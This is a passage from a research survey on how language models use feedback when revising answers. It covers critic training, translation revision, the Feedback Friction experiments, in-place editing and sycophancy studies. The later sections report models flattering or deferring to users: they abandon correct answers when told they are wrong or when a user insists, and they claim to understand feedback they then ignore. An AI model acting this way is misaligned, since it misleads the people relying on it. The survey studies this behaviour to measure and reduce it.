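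This comparison has no retry control, so the rise from 7.9% to 11.8% can't all be attributed to feedback. The differences between critics are more reliable, because each critic gave the solver the same opportunity to revise. CTRL also helped less with a solver it hadn't trained with. With GPT-4o as the solver, CTRL's feedback raised CodeContests accuracy from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-4o did better with feedback from the untrained Qwen model (35.4%) than from CTRL (33.4%). *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trains the critic and the solver in turn, so that the critic adapts to the solver's changing abilities.

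A critic trained to give accurate verdicts may still do little to improve the solver's answers. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) first trained a 14B critic on about 10,000 filtered critiques. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the critic's verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often located the error but offered only vague advice.

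Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised the solver's accuracy to 18.5%. Further training that also rewarded successful revisions raised it to 21.2%, while the same amount of further training on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6%. The reward for revisions therefore added 1.6 points, much less than the full 6.8-point rise over the solver's first attempts. With a stronger 14B solver, the reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME25 but slightly lowered it on two other tests.

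In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) sample several corrections after each critique and score the critique by the share that are right, which reduces the influence of luck. They also subtract a full point if a rule detects a hallucinated critique, since a solver can reach the right answer despite a false comment. The same model solves, criticises and corrects, so we can't tell from its higher scores which of the three skills improved.

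### What a user knows that the model doesn't

A user can tell a model something that it could not have found by reviewing its own answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested the value of such information in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions and used Gemini 3 Flash to make 2,000 faulty versions, each with one of four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. Gemini also wrote short replies in the style of a user, at three levels of detail. Two solver models revised the faulty answers with and without these replies, and a judging model that was given the planted error checked whether the revision had removed it.

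| User's message | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

About a third of the full benefit came from learning that the answer was wrong. Adding the fix gave the small model its largest gain, but in these cases the fix is nearly the same as the answer ("It should be True, not False"). The third row is therefore the best measure of useful guidance, and there feedback beat the bare verdict by 3 points for Gemini and 6 for Qwen. The weaker messages went to only 400 of the faulty answers, so differences this small are uncertain.

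Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 comments from real conversations. The share of revisions that dealt with the user's complaint rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. This is less convincing than the planted-error test because the judge assessed whether the revision addressed the comment, which favors a solver that has read the comment, even if the user was mistaken. Human checkers also agreed with the judge much less on real conversations than on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.24 against 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement).

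The researchers asked a judging model which of two revisions was better, without telling it about the error. In the 205 planted-error cases where Gemini had fixed the error only with feedback, the judge preferred the fixed answer 54.6% of the time and the faulty one 39.0% of the time. In similar cases from real conversations, it preferred the revision that addressed the complaint only 34% of the time. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, which probably influenced the judge's choices. An experiment that relies on such preferences could make feedback look useless when it has removed the errors.

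### Translations that got worse

*Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where feedback reduced translation quality. Seven open models translated parliamentary sentences in six directions, such as English to Spanish. Each model then commented on every translation, including its own, and scored it out of 100. The original translator received the comment and revised its translation once. Neither model had a reference translation.

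After translators revised with feedback, average quality fell from 83.46 to 82.13 on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that Liu and colleagues multiply by 100. Self-feedback did worst, at 81.40. Even when the best other model to give feedback was chosen for each translator and translation direction after seeing the scores, the average was 83.32, still below the original. When translators revised without feedback, on a smaller set of 2,700 examples, quality rose by 0.39. The sets differ, but the results suggest that revising with feedback was about 1.7 points worse than revising without it.

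The effect varied widely around this average. Quality rose by 3.29 points in German-to-Chinese translation, where the first translations scored about 71, and fell by 5.01 points in English-to-Spanish, where they scored about 88. The four translators with the highest first scores, apart from Qwen2.5-14B, ended below their starting point even with their best outside critic. As with right and wrong answers, a good first attempt has fewer errors to correct and more correct material that revision can spoil.

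Shorter comments did less harm. Liu and colleagues rewrote each of 29,400 comments in a short and a detailed version, keeping the score, main issue and recommendation the same. Revisions averaged 83.30 after the short version and 80.67 after the detailed one, and scores were higher after the short version for every translator in every direction. The 2.63-point gap probably overstates how much length matters in practice, because rewriting a comment lowered quality by 1.87 points even when the wording stayed close to the original. When the feedback models wrote short or detailed comments directly, the gap was 1.15 points.

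All of these scores come from automatic measures, and no person judged the translations. A reader may not notice a change of one or two points. Even so, a developer who assumed that another model's comments could do no harm would have added cost and probably lost some quality.

### Where feedback helps

Feedback helps most clearly when it contains something the solver could not have worked out. On Omni-MATH, Llama-8B solved 24.6% of the problems with retries, 20.7% with its own feedback and 51.8% with feedback from Gemma4-26B. With the same adviser, GPT-OSS-120B rose only from 67.8% to 69.7%, probably because Gemma's feedback gave it little new information. Some of Llama's gain may have come from copying answers that Gemma had worked out. The audit for leaks can't rule this out, because it covered only one solver, which was not Llama.

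Extra information doesn't help if the feedback model can't interpret it. On Codeforces, three Llama models were given test reports and wrote their own feedback, but all three did slightly worse than with plain retries. When a stronger model wrote the feedback from the reports, Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 14.5% to 45.9%.

The results also depend on which answers receive feedback. Cupiał and colleagues sent back only wrong answers, while Liu and colleagues sent back every translation, including the good ones. This difference alone can turn a gain into a loss, as one of Xie and colleagues' results shows. After five rounds of feedback from GPT-4o on the short Python tasks of MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder had corrected 4.3% of all the programs but broken 7.6%, so its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.6%. If a checking program had kept the right answers from being revised, the same corrections would have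 raised accuracy to about 82%. A developer with reliable tests can expect something like this higher figure, but otherwise has to rely on the feedback model to recognise which answers to leave alone.

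## Why do models fail to use correct feedback?

Even with feedback from the best models in the last section, solvers failed to solve many questions. Poor feedback explains some of those failures, but a solver can also read a correct comment and repeat its wrong answer. Measuring how often this happens requires feedback that is very likely to be right, and the simplest way to get it is to show the feedback model the answer key.

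### The Feedback Friction experiment

Jiang and colleagues did this in *Feedback Friction* with five solvers: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. These models came out between December 2024 and April 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Each solver had up to ten attempts at a question. It received feedback only after wrong answers, and its prompt contained all its earlier answers and the comments on them. There were nine tasks:

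- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500)
- factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA)
- multiple-choice tests (MMLU, the harder MMLU Pro, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions)
- multiplication of five-digit numbers, in base 10 and in base 16

The researchers compared three levels of feedback. The lowest was a bare statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle level, the solver commented on its own answer after seeing the correct one and, where available, a worked solution. For the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments using the same information. A program replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in a comment.

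Better feedback helped a great deal. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, Maverick solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems, eight more than when it was told only whether its answer was correct. On GPQA, the comments raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 96.5%. With feedback, Llama-3.3 eventually solved 92 of 122 TriviaQA questions that it almost never got right alone. "Feedback friction" is the paper's name for the failures that remained.

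### What the target accuracy measures

Jiang and colleagues compare each solver with a target accuracy, the score an ideal solver would get by acting on all the feedback it received. The best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. On base-16 multiplication, no solver got more than 20% right.

For the calculation, the paper refers to its classification of the errors that remained after ten attempts, but it gives no formula there. OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges and decided whether the solver had failed to follow clear and accurate feedback ("resistance"), the feedback had been poor, or something else had gone wrong. If A is the solver's final accuracy and r is the share of remaining errors that o4-mini put down to resistance, the natural reading is

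target accuracy = A + (1 − A)r

A solver that finishes at 80% accuracy, with 65% of its remaining errors attributed to resistance, would have a target of 93%. On this reading, the gap between a solver's accuracy and its target is just the share of questions on which o4-mini labeled the error as resistance. Any use of that label produces a gap, so the gap adds no evidence beyond the labels.

o4-mini classified the two Claude models' remaining errors as resistance to feedback in 63% to 65% of cases on MMLU Pro, about 72% on TriviaQA, 86% to 100% on GPQA and all cases on AIME. Some of these percentages are based on very few questions, and the 86% looks like six errors out of seven. The published classification also covers only the Claude models and four of the nine tasks, although the paper sets a target for every solver.

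Two people checked samples of the labels and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. This shows that people sort the errors the same way o4-mini does, but anyone would find it hard to tell a solver that ignored a comment from one that tried to follow it and couldn't.

### Was the feedback enough to find the answer?

In one AIME-style question, the task is to find the chance that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The right answer is 1/2, but Scout answered 1/4 because it treated the region around the centre as a rectangle half as long and half as wide. The feedback explained that the region has slanted edges. When the researchers asked Scout whether it had updated its understanding, it answered yes and restated the explanation correctly, but then gave 1/4 again. The feedback showed that Scout's method was wrong but didn't supply another, so Scout may have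 repeated its answer because it couldn't work out the area, rather than because it resisted the correction.

The paper's main example of resistance is even weaker. An MMLU question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Scout answered wheat, which the answer key marks wrong. After feedback to look for the cereal that first showed dramatic gains in yield, Scout answered wheat again. Norman Borlaug's wheat breeding in Mexico came before the new high-yield rice varieties, so Scout was probably right and the key wrong.

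Masking can also remove the fact a solver needs. If a solver doesn't know who wrote a novel, a comment with the name blanked out may narrow the search but can't supply the name. Some of the apparent resistance to feedback on TriviaQA is probably due to solvers not knowing the answer.

On other tasks, the masking hid very little. For base-16 multiplication, the feedback showed every partial product and hid only the final sum. In Jiang and colleagues' worked example, a solver that copied the visible steps would have had only one addition left to do. The very low scores on this task therefore suggest that the solvers couldn't add reliably in base 16 or didn't copy the steps. On tasks with higher scores, the visible steps may have inflated the result.

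The multiple-choice tests provide better evidence that models fail to use information, because a solver can rule out an option once it is told that option is wrong, regardless of the quality of the other feedback. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would score 100% by its fourth attempt. Maverick scored 85.9% after ten attempts. Jiang and colleagues observed that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options.

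### Remedies and possible causes

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. Making the solver's choice of words more random with each attempt barely helped. Adding a filter helped more. The solver wrote 25 answers, and a program discarded any that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy still fell short of the target on every test. The improvement also doesn't show that the solver made better use of the comments, because the program removed the failed answers for it.

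The researchers found no consistent link between solvers' resistance to feedback and how familiar the subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views. Longer calculations did not make solvers more resistant either, since Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit multiplication.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the questions that each of the three Llama models failed. Of the 198 GPQA questions, 29 were failed by at least one model, but only two by all three. They conclude that the questions themselves don't explain the failures. But if the models had failed independently, the chance of even one failure shared by all three would have been about 5%. Two shared failures suggest that some questions are harder to correct than others.

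Confidence was the one factor that did predict resistance. The researchers drew 50 answers from a solver after it had read the feedback, grouped identical final answers, and calculated the semantic entropy

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of each group. H is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. When H was low, feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors. When it was high, feedback corrected 40% to 80%. One preprint's abstract still lists overconfidence among the causes ruled out, and an earlier measure based on word probabilities had not predicted improvement. The abstract that Jiang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference says instead that confident answers resist correction.

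This finding is partly circular because the solver gave the 50 answers after reading the feedback. A low H on an unsolved question therefore means that the solver still gives one wrong answer nearly every time despite the feedback, which describes its resistance more than it explains it. Measuring H before the feedback would be a better test.

The solvers' own reports did not help explain why they failed to use feedback. In more than 95% of cases, they reported understanding it, including cases where they then ignored it.

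Newer models still fail to use some correct feedback. Gemini 3 Flash did not fix 4.4% of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted, even after a message that said how to fix them. However, it revised only once and hadn't made the errors itself.

### Editing the mistake instead of describing it

Jiang and colleagues always left the wrong answers in the solver's prompt. The solver may have anchored on them, as small programming models did in Verma's study, and so made less use of the feedback. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to remove this anchoring.

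Suppose the solver has written "25% + 10% = 35%, and 65% of $80 is $52". Ordinary feedback adds a message below this. With in-place feedback, an editor changes the first step to "the 10% applies to the reduced price", deletes everything that depended on the old step, including the $52 total, and has the solver continue from there.

In the main experiments, GPT-5-mini wrote the comments with access to the correct answer, which it had instructions not to reveal. For in-place feedback it also made the edits. To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers added a control in which the solver received the edited answer as a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in view. These are the shares of questions solved after nine rounds of feedback:

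| Test and solver | First answer | Comment as a message | Edited answer as a message | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Editing in place did best every time. The last two columns, which most closely test whether the old answers do harm, differ by 1.6 to 8.0 points. The solver also continues its own text in one case and replies to a message in the other, so this difference is not purely the effect of hiding the wrong answers.

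On GPQA, the edit accounted for most of the advantage over ordinary comments, since 15.1 of the 23.1 points for Qwen and 24.6 of the 26.2 for Gemma appeared even with the wrong answers in view. GPT-5-mini is much stronger than either solver, and by writing the corrected step it did work the solver would otherwise have had to do. But Choi and colleagues judged only 40.6% of its edits for Gemma on MATH-hard appropriate, so a careful human editor might achieve more.

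They also used logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, in which the solver fills in a grid from written clues. Here the feedback named up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Solvers didn't always enter these values, even though the feedback contained everything they needed to correct the named cells. With ordinary messages, solvers corrected a smaller share of the named cells in later rounds. The share of wrong cells that they corrected without being told eventually fell below 10%. Some decline is expected because solvers make the easy corrections first.

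To separate that from the effect of a long conversation, Choi and colleagues generated each reply again with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the prompt. The full conversation helped solvers keep cells that were already right, but it made Gemma and Llama worse at correcting cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned. For cells that the feedback had mentioned, the effect differed between models. This test can't measure the effect of the latest wrong answer, because that answer was in the prompt both times.

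Fifteen people who had written research papers also tried both methods while correcting a model's summaries. They rated in-place editing higher on all five questions and complained that with ordinary messages the model repeated mistakes and changed text they hadn't mentioned. They gave the highest ratings to being able to choose either method. They noted that editing is little use to someone who can't fix the mistake themselves.

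### Advice to check, or the missing fact

Correct feedback can still leave the hardest part to the solver. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this in *Guessing Without Momentum* with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They looked for points where the model had found a useful rule but then misread evidence that its own programs had printed.

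At five such points, they sampled the model's next reply many times. They either left the prompt unchanged, added five sentences advising the model to check its work, or added a computed note stating the fact it had missed. A reply counted as a match if its next step agreed with the one in a successful play.

| Game | Unchanged | Advice to check | Note with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25 | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
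| R11L | 15 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| FT09, level 2 | 2 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| FT09, level 1 | 7 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| TU93 | 3 of 32 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

The advice was sound, because checking would have revealed the error, but in four of the five cases it worked slightly or much worse than no message. The note worked best in all five. The comparison favors the note, though, because stating the missed fact nearly supplies the next move, just as "the 10% applies to the reduced price" leaves only arithmetic to do in the jacket question. The result shows that the model could use the fact once it had it, but had trouble finding it.

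The wording of the feedback also mattered. At another point, two computed descriptions of an action that ended the level had no effect in 32 replies. A human-written correction that directly addressed the model's mistaken claim changed 10 of 16 replies. A solver may fail to connect a true statement with the belief it contradicts.

Improving the model's next step didn't measurably improve its results over a whole game. Aioanei and colleagues combined such notes with other aids and had the model play 25 games 39 times each. The average score was 19.19 with this help and 18.84 without it, a difference well within what chance would produce. In a separate test, they restarted failed plays from a chosen point without any help, and the model completed the level in 19 of 40 tries, so even a fix that did nothing would have seemed to work about half the time if tried once from those points.

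They also trained the model to check its rules against the record of the game. Among replies that stated a rule, the share that included a check rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels completed on 30 new games fell from 141 to 55. The typical reply became more than three times as long while the time limit stayed the same, so the time spent checking may explain much of the drop. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no way to learn when checking was worth the time.

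### Training solvers to use feedback

If using feedback is a skill, training might improve it. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained solvers on conversations with a feedback model that saw the reference solution or test results. Because this information gave the feedback model its advantage, it could be a copy of the solver. After each wrong answer, the feedback model commented and the solver tried again. The solver received a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise, and training adjusted its weights to increase this reward.

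The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on Omni-MATH and tested it on 500 other problems from that set. They compared the new method with two controls. In one, the solver learned from questions paired with solutions. In the other, single-turn reinforcement learning, it earned the same reward for its first answer and never saw feedback. Both controls improved first answers as much as the new method did, but the new method outperformed them by more with each round of feedback.

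They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics. On HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied problems, it came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when both received feedback. The skill also carried over to other subjects where a feedback model helped:

| Task | Before training | Single-turn training | Training with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI grid puzzles | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
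| Codeforces programming | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini language puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

Linguini accounts for two-thirds of the total gain. In the tests of untrained models, a text search and a judging model together flagged leaks in only 0.3% of cases, although leaks are a concern on short-answer puzzles.

A more serious gap is that neither control was trained over several attempts. In one printed exchange, untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the same wrong answer three times, the last time without any reasoning. A solver that learned only to stop repeating rejected answers would do better, regardless of what was in the comments. To rule out this explanation, the experiment would need a solver trained over several attempts and told only "wrong" after each failure.

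Klissarov and colleagues also tested the model on ten tasks that had no feedback model, such as Wordle and solving a maze. It scored 4.8 points higher on average than before training, but three tasks accounted for 40 of the 48 points gained in total, and it got worse at editing code and at a word game. These results suggest that the model got better at tasks with many turns, a broader skill than using advice.

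In another version of the training, the solver also learned to predict the feedback model's comments. It could then comment on its own answers without seeing the solution, and it did better this way than with help from a feedback model that had the solution. Klissarov and colleagues call this surprising. The solver may have learned to find its own errors, but the extra training could also have made it better at solving the problems. The second explanation is less likely for the model in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, because its first answers in programming did not improve.

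Klissarov and colleagues describe training in which the solver received feedback only after wrong answers, from a model that knew the right one, so it nearly always gained by accepting the feedback. They ask whether this could encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user regardless of the facts. A solver trained this way gets little or no practice at rejecting bad feedback when its answer is already right.

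## When does feedback turn right answers into wrong ones?

A feedback model without the answer key will sometimes criticise a right answer, and a solver that accepts the criticism will replace that answer with a wrong one. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example in which two models reviewed a third model's answers to 1,000 MMLU questions and then gave their own. Each reviewer had answered 803 questions correctly when working alone, and 786 of the answers they reviewed were right.

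| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku 4.5 corrected slightly more errors but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, because it changed almost twice as many right answers to wrong ones. In this case, the reviewer's answer replaced the original. When the solver revises its own answer, the number of right answers lost also depends on how readily it defers to the reviewer.

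### Sending feedback on every answer

To measure these losses, an experimenter has to send feedback on right answers too, and some of that feedback has to be mistaken. The simplest design sends the same message, such as "your answer is wrong", after every answer. The message is false whenever the answer is right, but because it never changes, it gives the solver no information about whether its answer is right.

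A test of whether feedback turns right answers into wrong ones must also count the wrong answers that become right. *Are You Sure?* (2023) points out that a model that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

The best baseline for measuring the effect of criticism is the neutral review described earlier, because a solver may change a right answer on a second turn even without criticism. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) use a stricter version, replaying the same conversation with only the critical line deleted. They tested eleven leading models with messages that asserted the opposite answer and messages that only challenged the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, so a test with one wording is a poor measure of how easily a model gives in to pushback in general.

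### The chemistry study

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The model first imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, then learned from its own correct solutions, and finally learned to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones. After each stage, the researchers tested it on 5,000 reactions and replied to its first answer with one of five messages, whether or not the answer was right. The model could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it.

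| Second turn | Right answers lost, first stage | Wrong answers corrected, first stage | Right answers lost, last stage | Wrong answers corrected, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | 41.8% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| Neutral review | 5.7% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| "There may be an issue" | 10.6% | 2.8% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Told it is wrong | 31.0% | 6.3% | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| Told an evaluator marked it wrong | 26.6% | 5.2% | 30.1% | 5.8% |
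| Told it is correct | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

Over the three stages, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. After the last stage, its accuracy was 9.2 points lower than with the neutral review.

The measured effect of criticism on right answers depends heavily on the control. Compared with a neutral review, which also shows the model its old answer, being told "wrong" raised the rate at which right answers were lost about fivefold after the first stage and ninefold after the last. A fresh sample lost more right answers after the first stage than the message "wrong" did, so with fresh samples as the only control, criticism would seem to protect right answers. However, a fresh sample's losses are offset by its corrections.

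Even when the model was correctly told that its answer was wrong, it found the right one only about 6% of the time, while a fresh sample did so about 17% of the time. A developer with this solver and a perfect checking program would do better to sample again without showing the model the verdict.

The messages also differed in their instructions. The neutral review explicitly allowed the model to keep its answer, while the "wrong" message told it to find the error and "give the correct product". Some of the losses may therefore come from following that instruction. However, the message that there may be an issue had no such instruction, and the model still lost two to three times as many right answers after it as after the neutral review.

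Aneesh and colleagues suggest that the model never learned when to revise. Only 11% of the solutions it imitated contained a phrase like "wait" or "let me reconsider". They ran the feedback test on one 8B model and trained each stage once, so the rise in losses between stages may not be typical.

### Showing the solver its earlier reasoning

The chemistry model might have defended its answers better if it could have seen how it reached them. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on 100 multiple-choice questions that the model got right only some of the time. Ni recorded the model's first answer to each question, then asked it again with a note that "another participant" had chosen a particular option. The note named a tempting wrong option when the first answer was right, and the right option when it was wrong. Some notes also gave a paragraph of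 reasons, which were false for the wrong options and true for the right ones.

Ni tested three versions of the prompt. Before the note, one included nothing from the first attempt, one included only its answer, and one included its full reasoning and answer. Ni also ran each version without a note.

| Outcome and what the solver saw | No note | Bare note | Note with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost: nothing shown | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% |
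| Right answers lost: answer shown | 3.7% | 8.4% | 30.9% |
| Right answers lost: full reasoning shown | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected: nothing shown | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected: answer shown | 29.6% | 43.9% | 89.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected: full reasoning shown | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |

Showing the full reasoning almost eliminated the harm from wrong notes that gave no reasons, but it also prevented most of the corrections from right ones. Notes with reasons changed answers much more often, whether the reasons were true or false. After subtracting the changes that happened without a note, showing the reasoning still reduced corrections by 40 points for notes without reasons, compared with 7 points for notes with true reasons. The 7-point drop could be due to chance.

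Whether to show the reasoning depends on how often the notes are right. For bare notes, showing it prevents about 26 losses per 100 mistaken notes but also about 57 corrections per 100 correct ones, so it helps overall only if mistaken notes outnumber correct ones by more than about two to one. For notes that give reasons, the figures are about 20 and 24, so showing the reasoning helps overall once mistaken notes are slightly more common than correct ones.

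The protection doesn't seem to depend on the solver recognising its own work. When Ni attributed the same reasoning to another participant, bare notes turned only 1.0% of the solver's right answers wrong, and notes with reasons turned 16.1% wrong. Some of these losses may not be real, because a second model that checked the answer key did not accept it for 21 of the 100 questions. Without those questions, the protection was smaller, and it was no longer statistically reliable for notes with false reasons.

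### Room to reason

In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), four small open models first had to choose an option immediately, without any reasoning. Lee then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write either a short reply (up to 96 tokens, or 256 for OLMo) or a long one (up to 1,024 tokens). A program read the final choice from the probabilities that the model gave to the four answer letters, which avoids the extraction errors described earlier.

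| Model and test | Right answers lost, short → long | Wrong answers corrected, short → long | Net gain in points, short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 |

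With longer replies, the models corrected many more wrong answers and changed about as many right answers to wrong ones as before, or a few more. The same challenge therefore looks harmful or useful depending on how much the model can write. Even with longer replies, OLMo lost 1.2 points on ARC, where its initial accuracy was above the level at which its corrections and losses would cancel out.

Lee's experiment has no neutral review, which is a serious gap. The long reply was the model's first chance to reason about the question, so asking it to explain its answer and choose again, without challenging it, might have produced just as many corrections. The results show that short replies hide a model's ability to correct itself, but they don't show that the challenge helped.

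Lee also examined whether lost and corrected answers have a common cause inside the model. Lee trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity just after the challenge and before the reply. The training used only wrong first answers, and the probe learned to separate those that the model went on to correct from those it kept. Lee then tested whether the probe could pick out the right first answers that the model would abandon. It should be able to if a general readiness to switch causes both kinds of change.

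With short replies, the probe ranked an abandoned answer above a kept one 57% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone. The figure was 41% to 60% with long replies, and the probe added nothing to confidence. The activity it read did not depend on the length limit, so the difference must have arisen while the model wrote its reply. A readiness to switch answers seems to affect the outcome when the model has to answer quickly, but further reasoning can override it. The probe couldn't detect a common cause that arises during the reasoning.

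Lee then altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B while it answered without reasoning. This reduced lost answers from 6.1% to zero but also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change.

### A wrong hint beside the right evidence

A solver can lose right answers even when its prompt contains the evidence it needs. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had four open models answer hard research questions from memory, then asked each model the questions it got wrong again, this time with passages that contained the right answer. In one condition, the prompt had only the passages. In another, the conversation also contained the model's own wrong answer, stated confidently as an earlier reply. In a third, a user said they were certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

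In the table, a lost answer was right with the passages alone but not with the hint, and a gained answer is the reverse.

| Model | Questions | Confident earlier reply: lost / gained | Insistent user: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 523 | 102 / 18 | 179 / 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 17 / 7 | 67 / 5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 542 | 7 / 1 | 14 / 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 285 | 10 / 10 | 19 / 9 |

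The confident hint lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points, from 73.2% to 57.2%, and changed the other models' accuracy by no more than 2 points. Random changes between attempts should roughly cancel out, as Qwen3.5's did, but Nemotron changed 102 answers from right to wrong and only 18 from wrong to right, an imbalance far too large to be chance.

A model can lose a right answer without adopting the user's answer. Of the 67 right answers that gpt-oss lost to the insistent user, it replaced only 19 with the user's answer and declined to answer in 34 cases. A test that counted only agreement with the user would have missed most of these losses.

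The confident hint was the model's own earlier answer, so Nemotron's 102 losses are closer to anchoring than to deference. The insistent user's effect is also hard to interpret because the speaker, the wording and the request for confirmation all changed together. These results come from prompts that supplied the passages, and the models did no searching.

### Deference, orders and trust

One explanation for these losses is deference. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings may teach a model to agree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether deference in four leading models depends on the prospect of a user's approval. Each model was told either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false belief had about the same effect on the answers in both cases.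 The models also followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. The prospect of approval therefore doesn't seem necessary for deference, though training on approval may still have produced it.

Polite agreement with feedback is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. When OLMo wrote long replies on MMLU, it opened 80% of them with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

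A solver might instead treat criticism as an order to produce a different answer. This fits the chemistry model, which often changed its answer after criticism but seldom found a better one. It also gave up slightly fewer right answers when the verdict came from an evaluator than when it was just told "wrong", which would be surprising if it was deferring to authority. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models often changed their answers even when no speaker was named. They justified 95% of the harmful changes in that condition with claims about the subject matter and mentioned being asked to reconsider in only 1.4%.

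The third possibility is that the solver responds reasonably to a source it takes to be reliable. Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore their feedback, because it contained no information about the reaction. That standard seems too strict, since the solver had no way of knowing that the same verdict followed every answer. Suppose a solver's answer is right with probability p, and an evaluator rejects a share s of wrong answers and a share f of right ones. After a rejection, the probability that the answer is right is

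pf / (pf + (1 − p)s)

After the last stage of training, the chemistry model's first answers were right 41.6% of the time. If an evaluator rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a rejection lowers the probability that an answer is right from 41.6% to 7%. A solver that trusts this evaluator should switch to any alternative with more than a 7% chance of being right. In the experiment, the message rejected every answer, right or wrong, so the two rejection rates, f and s, were both 1 and the probability stayed at 41.6%.

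There is good evidence that models take a source's reliability into account. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. In Ni's placement experiment, attributing a wrong note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points for notes without reasons and about 25 for notes with reasons.

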